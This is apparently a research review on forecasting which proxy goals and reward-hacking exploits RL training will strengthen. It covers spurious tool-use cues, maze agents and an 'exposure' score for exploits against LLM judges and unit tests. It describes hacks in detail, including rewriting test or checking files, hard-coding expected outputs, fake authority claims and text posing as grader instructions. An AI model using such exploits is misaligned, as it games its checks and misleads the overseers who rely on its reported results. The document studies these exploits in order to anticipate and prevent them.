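Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later experiment in *Spurious Tool Use*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running Python code. In each run, they added one irrelevant cue to every factual question. After 30 training steps, they added the same cue to new mathematics problems and measured how much more often the model searched the web with the cue than without it.

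| Cue added to factual questions | Increase in searches on DeepMath problems | Increase in searches on GSM8K problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A line resembling a web index entry | 19.9 points | 39.2 points |
| A request to put the answer inside tags | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| The tag "REFERENCE" | 7.7 points | 20.1 points |

When Yang and colleagues instead added code-related cues to the mathematics problems, the cues had little effect on how often the model ran Python on factual questions. They attribute the difference to how much the model learned about each task. Its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on DeepMath. Training does little to link a behaviour to a cue if it doesn't make the behaviour more successful.

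A second comparison suggests that the cue's meaning also matters. Code-related cues on the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search and the cues predicted factual questions perfectly.

Neither measure of availability would easily have predicted this. Before training, the model searched on at most 0.4% of the mathematics problems, whichever cue they contained, so counting searches would have given no warning. All the cues were fixed text, so a probe could presumably have detected any of them. The cues that worked differed in how naturally they go with searching. A developer might detect this difference by measuring how much each cue raises the probability the model assigns to a search, even if it almost never samples one. Yang and colleagues didn't measure this, and they trained each model with only one random seed. The order of the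 cues also changes between the two columns of the table, so the experiment doesn't show which cue is strongest.

They also varied the share of cue-bearing questions that were factual, using the request for tags as the cue. At 80%, the cue still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points, but at 70% or below the rise was at most 2.1 points. The cue kept much of its influence even when a fifth of the questions that carried it were mathematics problems, whereas 1% or 5% contrary prompts had been enough to prevent this in two of the GPT-2 tasks. This is probably because an unnecessary search doesn't lower the model's reward if it still gets the answer right. When Yang and colleagues had another model judge each tool call and subtracted 0.5 for every unnecessary one, the cues lost nearly all their effect. A developer counting separating cases should therefore also consider how much reward the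 proxy loses in them.

### From CoinRun to colour and shape

Early work on goals in game-playing agents demonstrated proxy goals but did not forecast them. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent learned to run right because the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the result and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in testing.

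The same remedy worked less well in a maze. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The amount of variety an agent needs evidently depends on the game, but neither paper measured beforehand how easily the agent could learn the competing goals.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests. This might suggest that agents learn colour more readily than shape, which would be consistent with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that colour is easier than shape to decode from untrained image networks.

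Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents to examine that conclusion in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They first noticed a problem with the original test. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. Agents may sometimes have gone to the gem because they couldn't see the line.

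In one experiment, 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line in a simpler maze where objects stayed visible. Only the random seed varied, which determined both the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents went for the gem, although several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose the line, while others chose the gem. Most of these agents navigated well, so their training performance would not have revealed the difference in their preferences.

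Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of the variation to how images encode colour. An agent receives separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent trained on a yellow line can detect it through either the red or the green channel. On a black background, an agent that relied only on the red channel couldn't detect a green line and would go to the yellow gem because nothing else was visible. An agent that relied on the green channel could detect both and might choose the line. An apparent preference for colour over shape may therefore come from an arbitrary choice between two channels.

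To test this explanation, the researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. The agents split about evenly when choosing between a red line and a green line. In a regression, their choices between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in their choices between a red line and a yellow gem. This supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

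Another result goes against the explanation. Agents trained on a red line with a black background had only one channel to learn from, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected them to agree. But when given a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated well. A developer who trained only a few agents would almost certainly have missed this preference.

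These results cause two problems for a forecast. First, a list of features containing "colour" and "shape" would have omitted the one many agents were using, brightness in one channel. Second, a single measurement for the architecture can't predict different outcomes from different seeds, so a forecaster would have to measure each network at its own starting point or predict what share of runs will adopt each goal. Fine-tuning an assistant removes one source of this variation, because every run can start from the same pretrained weights, but the sampled responses will still differ between runs.

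### How earlier goals affect later ones

Developers usually train an assistant in several stages, so the goals it learns in one stage could affect what it learns in the next. Brown and Young (2026) studied this with 298 maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained each agent to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained many of them to reach a second object. Some mazes also contained a distractor, another object that didn't affect the reward.

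They then gave every agent 276 tests. Each test paired two of 24 objects, including some in colours or shapes that had never been goals, and they recorded which object the agent reached first across 100 mazes.

To check whether the choices were consistent, the researchers gave each object one score per agent, like a chess rating. The difference between two objects' scores determines the probability that the agent chooses one over the other. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's tests and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near ties, the higher-scoring object was the more popular one 89.73% of the time.

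This high figure measures how consistent the agents were, not how well anyone could forecast their goals. Brown and Young needed an agent's choices in about 200 tests to predict its choices in the other 69.

On average, agents sought objects that shared the training goal's shape more than objects that shared its colour, but this varied between goals. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black was the weakest feature, probably because the maze walls were also black.

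Agents could keep seeking the features of an earlier goal after training on a new one. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of training could therefore change what the agent sought, although Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

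### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method for predicting these choices, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent, which has 4.8 million adjustable numbers, with a simulated learner that has ten. The calculation has four steps.

It begins by describing each object with a list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones, which marks the object's colour and shape among four colours and six shapes. The simulated agent assigns an object the value

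$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $w$ holds the ten adjustable numbers. The table $S$, called the saliency matrix, controls how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another.

The values then determine the agent's choices. With objects $a$ and $b$ in the maze, the probability of reaching $a$ first is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1}.$$

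The 1 represents the possibility that the agent reaches neither object.

Next, the method simulates training. It adjusts $w$ in small steps to increase

$$J = P(\text{goal}) + \tau\,h(P(\text{goal})).$$

The second term, where $h$ is entropy, stops the simulated agent from becoming completely certain of reaching the goal. With no distractor, training pushes the goal's value toward $1/\tau$. If the real agent had a second training stage, the simulation of that stage starts from the values of $w$ at the end of the first.

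The last step is to fit $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ so that the simulated choices match the real ones as closely as possible. The fit involves 57 numbers, which are the same for all the agents.

A simplified calculation shows how the method reproduces the observed effects. Brown and Young's fit gives red a strength of 4.5, diamonds 3.5 and crosses 8.9, and sets $1/\tau$ at about 1.43. Suppose that every feature starts with a value of zero and that learning about one doesn't affect the others. Training on an object then raises its total value to 1.43 and divides the increase between its colour and shape in proportion to their strengths.

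| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

An agent trained on the red cross values its shape more than its colour, while one trained on the red diamond values colour more than shape. If an agent trains on the diamond first, the red cross already has a value of 0.81 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Only 0.62 remains to be learned, so the cross shape gets 0.41 instead of 0.95. The second stage doesn't lower the value of diamonds, so the agent keeps its earlier preference. If the two goals had no features in common, the second would start from zero and the training order wouldn't matter.

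### How well the method predicts new agents

Brown and Young measured the gap between predicted and observed choices with the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. In one test, they held out a quarter of the training sequences. In a harder test, they fitted the method only to agents with one training stage and predicted the choices of agents with two.

| Method | Error on held-out training sequences | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
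| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| The same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| The same, with each feature learned separately | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

In both tests, the method's error was less than half that of an uninformed guess. When the method was fitted to all the data, its error was 0.151. No method that only adds the values of colour and shape could have had an error below 0.125 on this data, even with separate values for each agent.

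An agent's earlier goal matters, because using only the last stage made the predictions much worse. The order of the stages matters less, since ignoring it raised the error by only 0.002 on the held-out sequences and by 0.017 on the two-stage agents. Brown and Young conclude that order explains a small part of the overall variation and that their method may not fully capture its effects.

They also report that the method predicts the more popular object 88% of the time, or 79% when they exclude outcomes in which the agent reached neither object. The 79% is probably the fairer comparison with the 89.73% from scores fitted to each agent, because those scores also compare only the two objects. Both of the method's figures come from the data used to fit it, so the table is better evidence about new agents.

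### Whether salience was measured or inferred

The method successfully forecasts the goals of two-stage agents, but this doesn't test whether availability measured before training predicts the goal, because Brown and Young infer the strengths in $S$ from the choices of trained agents. To use the method, a developer would first have to train many agents and observe what they pursue. The developer could then predict the results of other training sequences with the same objects and network.

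To test the availability forecast, researchers would have to measure how easily the untrained network can extract each colour and shape, and compare the result with the fitted strengths. Hermann and Lampinen's ranking, which puts colour ahead of shape, would have been wrong on average for these agents. Their networks and images were different, so this isn't a fair test, but it shows why a ranking from one system can't replace a measurement on another.

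The random seed is a further difficulty because Brown and Young trained each agent only once. They argue that the many similar training sequences partly make up for this. Averages over many agents should be fairly reliable, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that some individual agents would have chosen differently with another seed. The remaining error in the table could reflect chance, features the method omits, or both.

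If the effects of earlier goals carry over to assistants, a developer would need to measure more than extractability before each training stage. Suppose an assistant learns from human ratings to produce long answers, and a later stage rewards correct answers that also tend to be long. Latent policy gradients would predict a stronger preference for length and less learning about correctness than if the later stage had come first. A probe could show how easily the model detects length, but not how much the first stage taught it to favour length. The developer could measure that preference by sampling the model's answers before the second stage.

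## Measuring how often a policy finds an exploit and a grader rewards it

Sampling a model's answers before a training stage shows which exploits it already produces, not only which cues it can read. Whether reinforcement learning then strengthens an exploit depends on the grader. If the grader rejects every attempt, training makes the exploit rarer.

Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply an exploit's propensity $\hat{p}$, its share of the starting policy's responses, by its *false-positive rate* (FPR), which is how often the grader accepts it as a correct answer. The product is the exploit's *exposure*,

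$$\text{exposure} = \hat{p} \times \text{FPR},$$

which is the share of all responses that earn reward through that exploit at the start of training. Multiplied by the number of responses in a training step, it gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. The exposures below are in this unit, for steps of 256 responses.

Suppose the coding assistant hard-codes the expected outputs in 3% of its responses and edits the test file in 0.8%, and the grader accepts 60% of the hard-coded responses and 90% of those with edited tests. With 256 responses per step, hard-coding earns about $256 \times 0.03 \times 0.6 = 4.6$ rewards per step, and editing the tests earns about $256 \times 0.008 \times 0.9 = 1.8$. The forecast from exposure is therefore that hard-coding will spread first, although someone who audited only the grader would worry most about edited tests.

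### Planting exploits at known rates

Lyu and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on mathematics problems, with language models as judges. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. A separate rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were correct.

The 14 families of exploits came from earlier studies of judges. They include meaningless symbols, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, text made to look like instructions to the grader, and opening phrases with no answer after them. To measure false-positive rates, the researchers chose one string from each family in advance and submitted it to each judge as the answer to 471 problems. They measured particular strings because a string's rate can differ from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points.

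They tested seven judges, using four for the main analysis and three to check whether the results carried over. On the policy's ordinary answers, the six judges they checked had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect answers) between 93% and 99%. The judges differed far more on the exploits. One accepted each string on at most 0.4% of the problems, while another accepted two of the strings on more than 60%.

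The original policy almost never produced any of the exploits, so the researchers raised its propensities before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploit strings. Each exploit family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three random seeds so that every family had each share once. Without this rotation, propensity and acceptance might have risen together, for instance because the judges accepted a format that the policy already favoured. The researchers then measured each fine-tuned policy's propensities from 4,000 responses on hard problems and 4,000 on easy ones.

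The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four covered every combination of the four main judges, hard or easy problems, and the three seeds. Nine used the held-back judges on hard problems, and three were controls whose fine-tuning data contained no exploits. An exploit "took off" when it passed the five-point threshold described earlier, and the first to take off was the winner.

### Exposure compared with its two factors

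An exploit became common in 12 of the 36 runs, and each time it was the one with the highest exposure. In five of those 12 runs, that exploit had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate.

| Score used for the forecast | Winners it ranked first, out of 12 | AUROC, four main judges | AUROC, three held-back judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
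| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 | 0.979 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 | not given |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank exploits | 0.379 | not given |

AUROC here is the chance, across all the runs, that an exploit that took off scored higher than one that didn't. By this measure, exposure is only slightly better than the false-positive rate, and with the held-back judges the difference could be due to chance. But many of the comparisons are easy, because an exploit that the judge always rejects can't spread, and the false-positive rate is enough to rule it out. Picking the winner among several exploits that the judge accepts is harder, and there the false-positive rate was right only half the time.

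A judge's accuracy was a misleading guide to whether a policy would exploit it. On hard problems, an exploit became common in all three runs with a judge whose balanced accuracy was 97.9%, but in only one run with its base model, whose balanced accuracy was 93.3%. The more accurate judge accepted a lone symbol as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the base model. Accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how a judge will grade answers that an ordinary policy almost never gives.

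The 12 correct forecasts are not fully independent. The runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, one for each seed, so the same propensities appear in several runs.

Exposure also helped to forecast whether any exploit would take off. In the main runs, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took off. In seeded runs on hard problems, some exploit took off in 12 of the 13 runs with an exposure of at least 1.92, and in none of the other eight. The researchers chose this cut-off using the runs with the four main judges, so it fits those runs partly by construction. In runs with the held-back judges, it correctly predicted whether an exploit would take off in eight out of nine.

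### Predictions recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten more experiments before running them. In six of these, they planted only two exploits, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its factors led to different predictions.

One pair closely resembled the invented example. The policy falsely claimed authority for its answer in 2.1% of responses, and the judge accepted that string 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. It gave an unsupported explanation of why its answer was correct in 0.6% of responses, and the judge accepted that string 90% of the time, for an exposure of 1.35. The false claim of authority won, as predicted. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in all six runs, whereas the false-positive rate alone was wrong in four and propensity alone in the other two.

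In all six cases, the leading exploit had 2.3 to 3.8 times the exposure of the other exploit, and the researchers trained a policy only if the ranking stayed the same in at least 90% of simulated repetitions of the measurements. They dropped one planned pair because the disagreement they wanted to test appeared in only 55% to 66% of the repetitions. The results therefore don't show how often exposure predicts the right exploit when two exploits have similar exposure.

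In the other four runs, the researchers repeated earlier experiments with one exploit blocked by a rule, as a developer might do after finding a flaw in a judge. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate did so in none. Two runs blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often, and the winner stayed the same in both. The other two blocked the previous winner. Another exploit then took over, and the first take-off came only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. A developer who fixes one flaw at a time may therefore gain very little.

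The failed prediction was for an exploit that imitates a system message. The judge accepted responses with this exploit 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of all the starting policy's responses. GRPO compares each response with others to the same problem, so training barely reinforces an exploit that does only slightly better than average. This exploit stayed rare, and the one ranked third by exposure became dominant.

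Lyu and colleagues propose a score that takes the average into account:

$$\hat{p}\,\frac{\text{FPR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}},$$

where $q_0$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. If $q_0$ is 0.26, the fraction is 0.09 for an exploit accepted 30% of the time and 0.78 for one accepted 60% of the time. This score raised the AUROC with the four main judges from 0.974 to 0.993. It would not have saved the failed prediction, though, because it ranked a different exploit first and the real winner second.

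Exposure also roughly predicted when an exploit would take off. In the main runs, the first exploit took off at a step close to 281 divided by its exposure. In the invented example, that would be about step 60 for hard-coding, or about step 150 for editing the tests if hard-coding weren't there. This is probably because an exploit takes off after a few hundred rewards, and exposure is the initial rate of those rewards. In the nine later runs where exposure had correctly predicted the winner, the take-off always fell within the 90% window recorded in advance. But the windows were wide (one prediction of step 82 had a window from 44 to 153), and in all six runs with two planted exploits, the take-off came earlier than the central prediction.

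### Why exploits spread on hard problems

Exploits became common only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in only one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven of eight, exploits with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed rare. In twelve pairs of runs, the two runs differed only in whether they used the hard or easy problems. An exploit became common on the hard problems in seven of these pairs and on the easy problems in none.

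GRPO's scoring helps explain why, since an accepted response has a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer of the others in its group. Over the first ten steps, the judges that accepted exploits passed 19% to 23% of all responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. By the formula given earlier for groups of eight, an accepted response has an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The judges accepted exploits equally often on both sets, but each accepted exploit changed the policy about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems.

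Rejected exploits matter too, because each has a negative advantage. Suppose a judge accepts an exploit 60% of the time. On hard problems, where the judge accepts 21% of all responses, the fraction in the adjusted score is 0.96. On easy problems, where it accepts 64%, the fraction is −0.08, so training would make the exploit slightly less common. Measuring exposure on a mixture of tasks could hide this difference, so it would be better to measure propensity and acceptance separately on the tasks that the policy usually fails.

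The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of two collections, so difficulty may not account for the whole effect. There is some evidence from coding that difficulty matters. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026) built CATCH, a coding testbed with deliberate loopholes. According to Lyu and colleagues' summary of that work, a model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both affect when hacking emerges.

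### When a second exploit takes over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it forecasts which exploit will take off first but not which will dominate at the end. In four of the runs with two planted exploits, the judge accepted the other exploit more often than the one that took off first. In three of these runs, the other exploit took off 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300.

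In the coding example, suppose that early in training the grader accepts 20% of all responses to a hard task. It accepts hard-coded programs 60% of the time and edited test files 90% of the time. Both exploits do much better than average, but hard-coding grows faster because the policy tries it more often. Once most responses are hard-coded, the average acceptance rate approaches 60%. Hard-coding then does little better than average, while editing the tests still does much better. The assistant will switch to editing the tests if it still tries that occasionally. In the fourth of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the rival exploit had disappeared from the policy's responses by this stage, and the dominant exploit stayed dominant.

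In six runs across all the experiments, another exploit took off after the first, and each time the grader accepted the later exploit more often. After predicting which exploit is likely to win, a developer should therefore keep watching every exploit that the grader accepts more often than that one.

### Exploits that nobody planted

The evidence for exposure comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers. The exploits were already known, and in the main runs the planted strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Without planting, exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted every exploit, about 70 times lower than for any winner. No exploit became common in the three control runs, which fits the forecast but is a weak test of it.

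The doses also provide only moderate evidence that raising propensity causes exploitation. With the four main judges, exploits took off in 0 of 112 opportunities when planted at 0.3%, 2 of 112 at 1.2%, and 7 of 112 at 4.0%. This trend is in the expected direction but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.056$).

Exploits can spread during training even when no one planted them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grading errors in this kind of training. In one study, a policy trained against a language-model judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into giving empty answers. Only the random seed differed between runs, so a forecast for a setup like this one would have to be a probability. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a grading error depends less on how common it is than on whether the policy can find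 and reproduce it. Their evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

The unit tests in coding datasets contain natural errors of this kind. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured them in MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. This count measures exposure directly, without a list of known exploits. It predicted well which tasks would reward such programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between the count and the rewards those programs earned.

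Those errors did not spread, however. Zhang trained the model for 400 steps with each of five seeds, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed at its starting level. Training with the original tests gave rewards 8.4 percentage points higher than training with the larger set, but performance on new tasks was only 0.2 points lower. By comparison, an exposure of 1.92 in Lyu and colleagues' runs is just 0.75% of responses. The outcomes probably differed because the coding errors had little in common. In the largest group, all 55 wrong programs were different, so rewarding one did little to make the others more likely. A developer should therefore calculate exposure for a single behaviour that the policy can repeat across tasks, not for all grading errors together.

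The larger set of tests wasn't fully reliable either. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that appeared to have been wrongly rewarded, and only about 48% turned out to be wrong. Measuring exposure against a second grader therefore requires checking that grader's errors as well.

Correctly forecasting which exploit will win isn't enough to predict how much damage it will do. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a grader that accepted any response containing a chosen keyword. When the keyword was a polite opening word, the model added it to mostly sound reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off below the level reached with a correct grader. When the keyword was associated with programming, the model began writing code and making up the code's output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy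 was 64.3% with the polite word and 0.6% with the programming word, compared with 85.6% with the correct grader.

The loss of accuracy tracked the keyword's initial frequency multiplied by its conditional advantage, roughly the advantage that responses containing the keyword receive. When the grader rewarded a keyword only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Both results agree with Lyu and colleagues' adjusted score, which counts acceptance only to the extent that it exceeds the average. They also explain how a grader can ruin a training run even if it accepts very few wrong answers at the start.

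False-positive rates can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that had no reference answers and correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models, but only 17% of those from stronger ones. If a policy's mistakes become more convincing as it improves, an audit of the grader will gradually become outdated.

### Exploits learned from fine-tuning data

A policy can acquire a propensity to hack from ordinary fine-tuning data, even if no one planted it deliberately. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using arithmetic puzzles in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives a file containing the puzzle and another containing the program that checks the solution, and it can rewrite both. A response counts as hacking if the check passes but the original puzzle remains unsolved, so the researchers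 could measure hacking exactly.

They first trained eight models with GRPO alone, and two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before repeating the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the check, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these passed because o4-mini had cheated.

After this fine-tuning, the six models still hacked at a rate close to zero, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached peak rates between 80% and 90%. The other four hacked much less, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout, and it solved more puzzles than under any other remedy they tried.

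A small sample could easily miss a propensity that low. If a policy uses an exploit in 0.2% of its responses, 100 samples will contain no examples of it about 82% of the time. If an exploit appears in none of Lyu and colleagues' 4,000 samples, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, and its exposure is at most 0.19.

To test the effect of the share of cheating solutions separately from the amount of data, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on exactly 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating. All three began hacking latest when the share was 5%. The same share led to very different hacking rates in different models. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a rate of about 80% at every share, so the share affected only how soon it began hacking. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share and at roughly half with the higher ones.

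The fine-tuning data may also influence which exploit a model uses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned on examples of o4-mini cheating, almost always rewrote the checking program. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number instead. This difference is consistent with a forecast based on propensity, although the two models also differ in size.

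Training on one exploit can raise the propensity for another. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to rewrite a checking program during training, then cheated by hard-coding answers on HumanEval, a set of Python problems that wasn't part of the training. Among its HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. A developer should therefore remeasure the propensity for every exploit on the list after each training stage, including exploits that the stage never rewarded.

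### Estimating exploits too rare to sample

Counting exploits becomes impractical when one appears only once in hundreds of thousands of responses, though a long training run might still sample it. In 2026, the research group EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates with *importance sampling*, which samples in a way that makes a rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for that change.

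The method relies on the idea that a reasoning model usually thinks about an exploit before carrying it out. The researchers take the first words of some reasoning that leads toward an exploit, place them at the start of the model's own reasoning, and let the model continue. They then give each successful exploit a weight that reflects how likely the model was to begin that way by itself. For one problem, the estimate is

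$$\hat{p}(\text{exploit}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of attempts, and $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. The opening words of attempt $i$ are $y_i$. The model under study would write them with probability $p(y_i)$, and the source of the openings would write them with probability $q(y_i)$.

Suppose the source writes a certain opening 10% of the time, while the model being studied writes it 0.001% of the time, and the opening leads to an exploit in 40% of attempts. Ordinary sampling from the model would find an exploit with this opening about once in 250,000 responses. When the source writes the openings, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success has a weight of $0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001$. The estimate is $0.04 \times 0.0001 = 0.000004$, which is also one in 250,000.

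The openings have to encourage the exploit while remaining natural for the model. EleutherAI's method, *reasoning interpolation*, fine-tunes a copy of the model on problems paired with exploits, without any reasoning. When the copy then writes its own reasoning, it tends to lead toward exploits but still resembles the original model's. Five-word openings from this copy were far more probable under the original model than openings from Claude or from a fine-tuned model of another family.

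EleutherAI tested the method on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using coding problems with deliberately flawed graders. They fine-tuned the model on 14 types of exploit and tracked how often it used other types as training progressed. The table compares their estimates with rates measured by ordinary sampling.

| Training step | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
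| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

At the first three points, the estimates were too low by factors of about 60 to 100,000. By step 76, the estimate exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a rate. In theory the method is right on average, but a few attempts with very large weights dominate the total, and most samples miss them.

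Early in training, at step 15, 62.5% of the successful exploits had no exploit-related words in their reasoning. The model had reasoned normally and happened to write code that exploited the flaw. Openings about exploiting the grader missed almost all of these cases, so a low estimate doesn't show that an exploit is too rare for training to find.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The researchers fitted a line to the first few estimates for each type of exploit and used its slope to predict whether the rate would ever pass 10%. The slope had an AUROC of 0.90 using checkpoints up to about step 5, and 1.00 using checkpoints up to about step 14. With openings from an unrelated model, the AUROCs were 0.63 and 0.82.

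EleutherAI acknowledges that this was an easy test. Of the ten cases in which exploits stayed below 10%, eight came from models trained on unrelated data and only two from the exploit-trained model, so the test mostly measured whether the method could distinguish between these models. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning, in which every example contained an exploit, so the test doesn't show whether the slope would give a warning in reinforcement learning, where the policy has to discover exploits itself.

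A simpler alternative is to calculate the probability the model assigns to a known exploit, which requires no sampling. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, this worked as well as counting, with an AUROC of 0.976 once they combined it with the false-positive rate. In EleutherAI's test, it did no better than guessing. The results probably differ because Lyu and colleagues' exploits were short, fixed strings, whereas a model can write an exploit in code in many ways and may reason at length first. In that case, the probability of one example is a poor guide to how often the model will produce any version of the exploit.

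### Differences between model families

Models that are equally able to find exploits can differ greatly in how often they use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, an earlier report from the same project, compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS family with Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. The researchers fine-tuned models from both families on 371 examples of 13 exploit types, then tested them on 13 other types. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen 3 32B both succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20b used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%.

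A developer who measured propensity by asking the models to cheat would have rated these two as equally risky. The second result is more relevant to the forecast, because training prompts don't normally ask for exploits. It also fits what EleutherAI had seen in reinforcement learning, where Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks in those runs were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed graders had missed.

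Qwen 3 models aren't always resistant, though. The 8-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI struggled to train to reward hack is also one of the two that reached 80% to 90% in Countdown-Code after fine-tuning on contaminated solutions. The exploits there were simpler, and the model had seen examples of them. A developer therefore can't infer a policy's propensity to exploit from its model family or its behaviour in another environment, and has to sample the starting checkpoint on the tasks and prompts that training will use.

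## Predicting when hacking takes over a training run

Deng and colleagues found in 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems that a starting policy's hacking rate is not enough to forecast when hacking will take over. Some policies that hacked more before training took much longer to reach hacks in half of their rollouts. Others hardly hacked at first, then found an exploit and amplified it quickly.

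The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the prompt said that a function named `run_tests()` would evaluate the program, but did not show the function. A model could write its own version, and the grader gave full reward whenever that version passed. In the other 20 runs, a program earned full reward by passing just the examples in the prompt, so a model could hard-code their outputs. The researchers also had a full set of tests for every problem, which they used to label each program as correct, a hack or neither.

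Even among runs with the same starting policy, hacking started at different points in training depending on the order of the problems and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. More rollouts per problem could make hacking start earlier, probably because rare exploits turn up sooner. If a policy hacks a problem in 1% of rollouts, the chance of at least one hack is about 15% with 16 rollouts and about 47% with 64.

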